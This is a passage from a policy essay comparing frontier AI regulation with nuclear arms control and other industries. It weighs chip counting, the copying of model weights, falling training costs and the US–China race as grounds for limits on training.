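The most capable models of 2026 fit the nuclear description better than models did when Vermeer wrote in 2024. Vermeer could then fairly object that accounts of AI catastrophe lacked the detail of nuclear war plans. The Hugging Face hack gave regulators a specific failure to examine, though it was not a catastrophe. Vermeer also expected a pause to be more likely to succeed after an incident that made the danger obvious, and OpenAI paused some training after the hack. But it paused alone, and Vermeer thought success would also depend on trusted organisations that could get everyone to agree.

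Klyman and Piliero (2024) criticize the nuclear comparison more directly in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs. They accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. But they argue that the differences matter more. AI has no separate military process for inspectors to look for, since a model that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help someone make a nerve agent. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first bombs. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable models and governments two. People can copy a released model endlessly, and retraining can cheaply remove its safeguards.

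Their contrast between civil and military work is too sharp. They describe reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, but Britain, France and Japan all pursued it commercially, and the dispute with Iran is largely about how much enrichment a peaceful programme needs. The 1946 consultants rejected a simple ban on bombs because the two kinds of work overlapped. Their points about private ownership and copying are much stronger.

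Klyman and Piliero therefore suggest agreements that limit what countries do with AI, like the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to keep their warships from manoeuvring dangerously close to each other. Such agreements can outlast changes in technology because they don't depend on it. But they regulate only use, so they would not prevent an accident during training. Klyman and Piliero also allow for upstream measures, including risk assessments before release and advance notice of large training runs.

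*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended "trust but verify" to California's governor, drew on different industries: the internet, tobacco and energy. Early technical choices on the internet proved hard to reverse, while tobacco and oil companies misrepresented what they knew about the harm their products did. The report concludes that governments should act early. It does not accuse AI companies of the same conduct, and it cautions that "history may rhyme but never repeats precisely". Its comparisons are good evidence for disclosure rules of the kind California adopted. They are weaker evidence for limits on training, since none of the three industries had to stop developing a product before it existed.

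### Where frontier AI differs most

Frontier AI resembles nuclear material during training, which needs a large stock of specialised chips. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, it resembles cryptography, so a regulator who treats both stages alike will get at least one of them wrong.

Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by counting what remains, but they cannot detect a copied model this way because the original stays in place. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers can guard the weights and watch for unusual transfers, but once a copy has left, no inspector can confirm that every copy has been deleted.

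Falling training costs weaken the control point even if nobody leaks anything. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers needed less and less computation to reach a given level of performance. Suppose better methods cut the amount needed by two-thirds each year. A result that takes $100 million of computing today would take about $4 million three years later, even if chip prices stayed the same, and more organisations could afford it. By contrast, physics keeps the amount of plutonium a bomb needs roughly constant, and CFC producers never found a way to make the gas in a small workshop. The closest parallel in the other cases is DNA synthesis, where benchtop machines are moving production out of the suppliers' factories.

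The newest models still need resources that few companies have, so regulators can find the developers at the frontier. But they cannot confine a particular ability to those developers for long. A limit on training could delay the spread of, say, expert hacking, as export rules delayed the spread of strong encryption. The delay would be useful if hospitals and power companies used it to repair their software. It would also give developers time to learn how to control a new kind of model before building a stronger one.

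How quickly abilities spread also affects the argument about China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safety rules gains too short a lead to justify it. This is a good argument against racing, but the same figures also show that a limit binding only American developers would achieve little.

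Chips are the best remaining basis for an agreement that binds both sides, because inspectors can count them and each country can see that the other accepts the same check. Counting chips will be most useful while dangerous training still takes a large data centre. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to improve their methods because the physics did not change, but governments may have only a few years to count chips before the models they worry about need far fewer of them.
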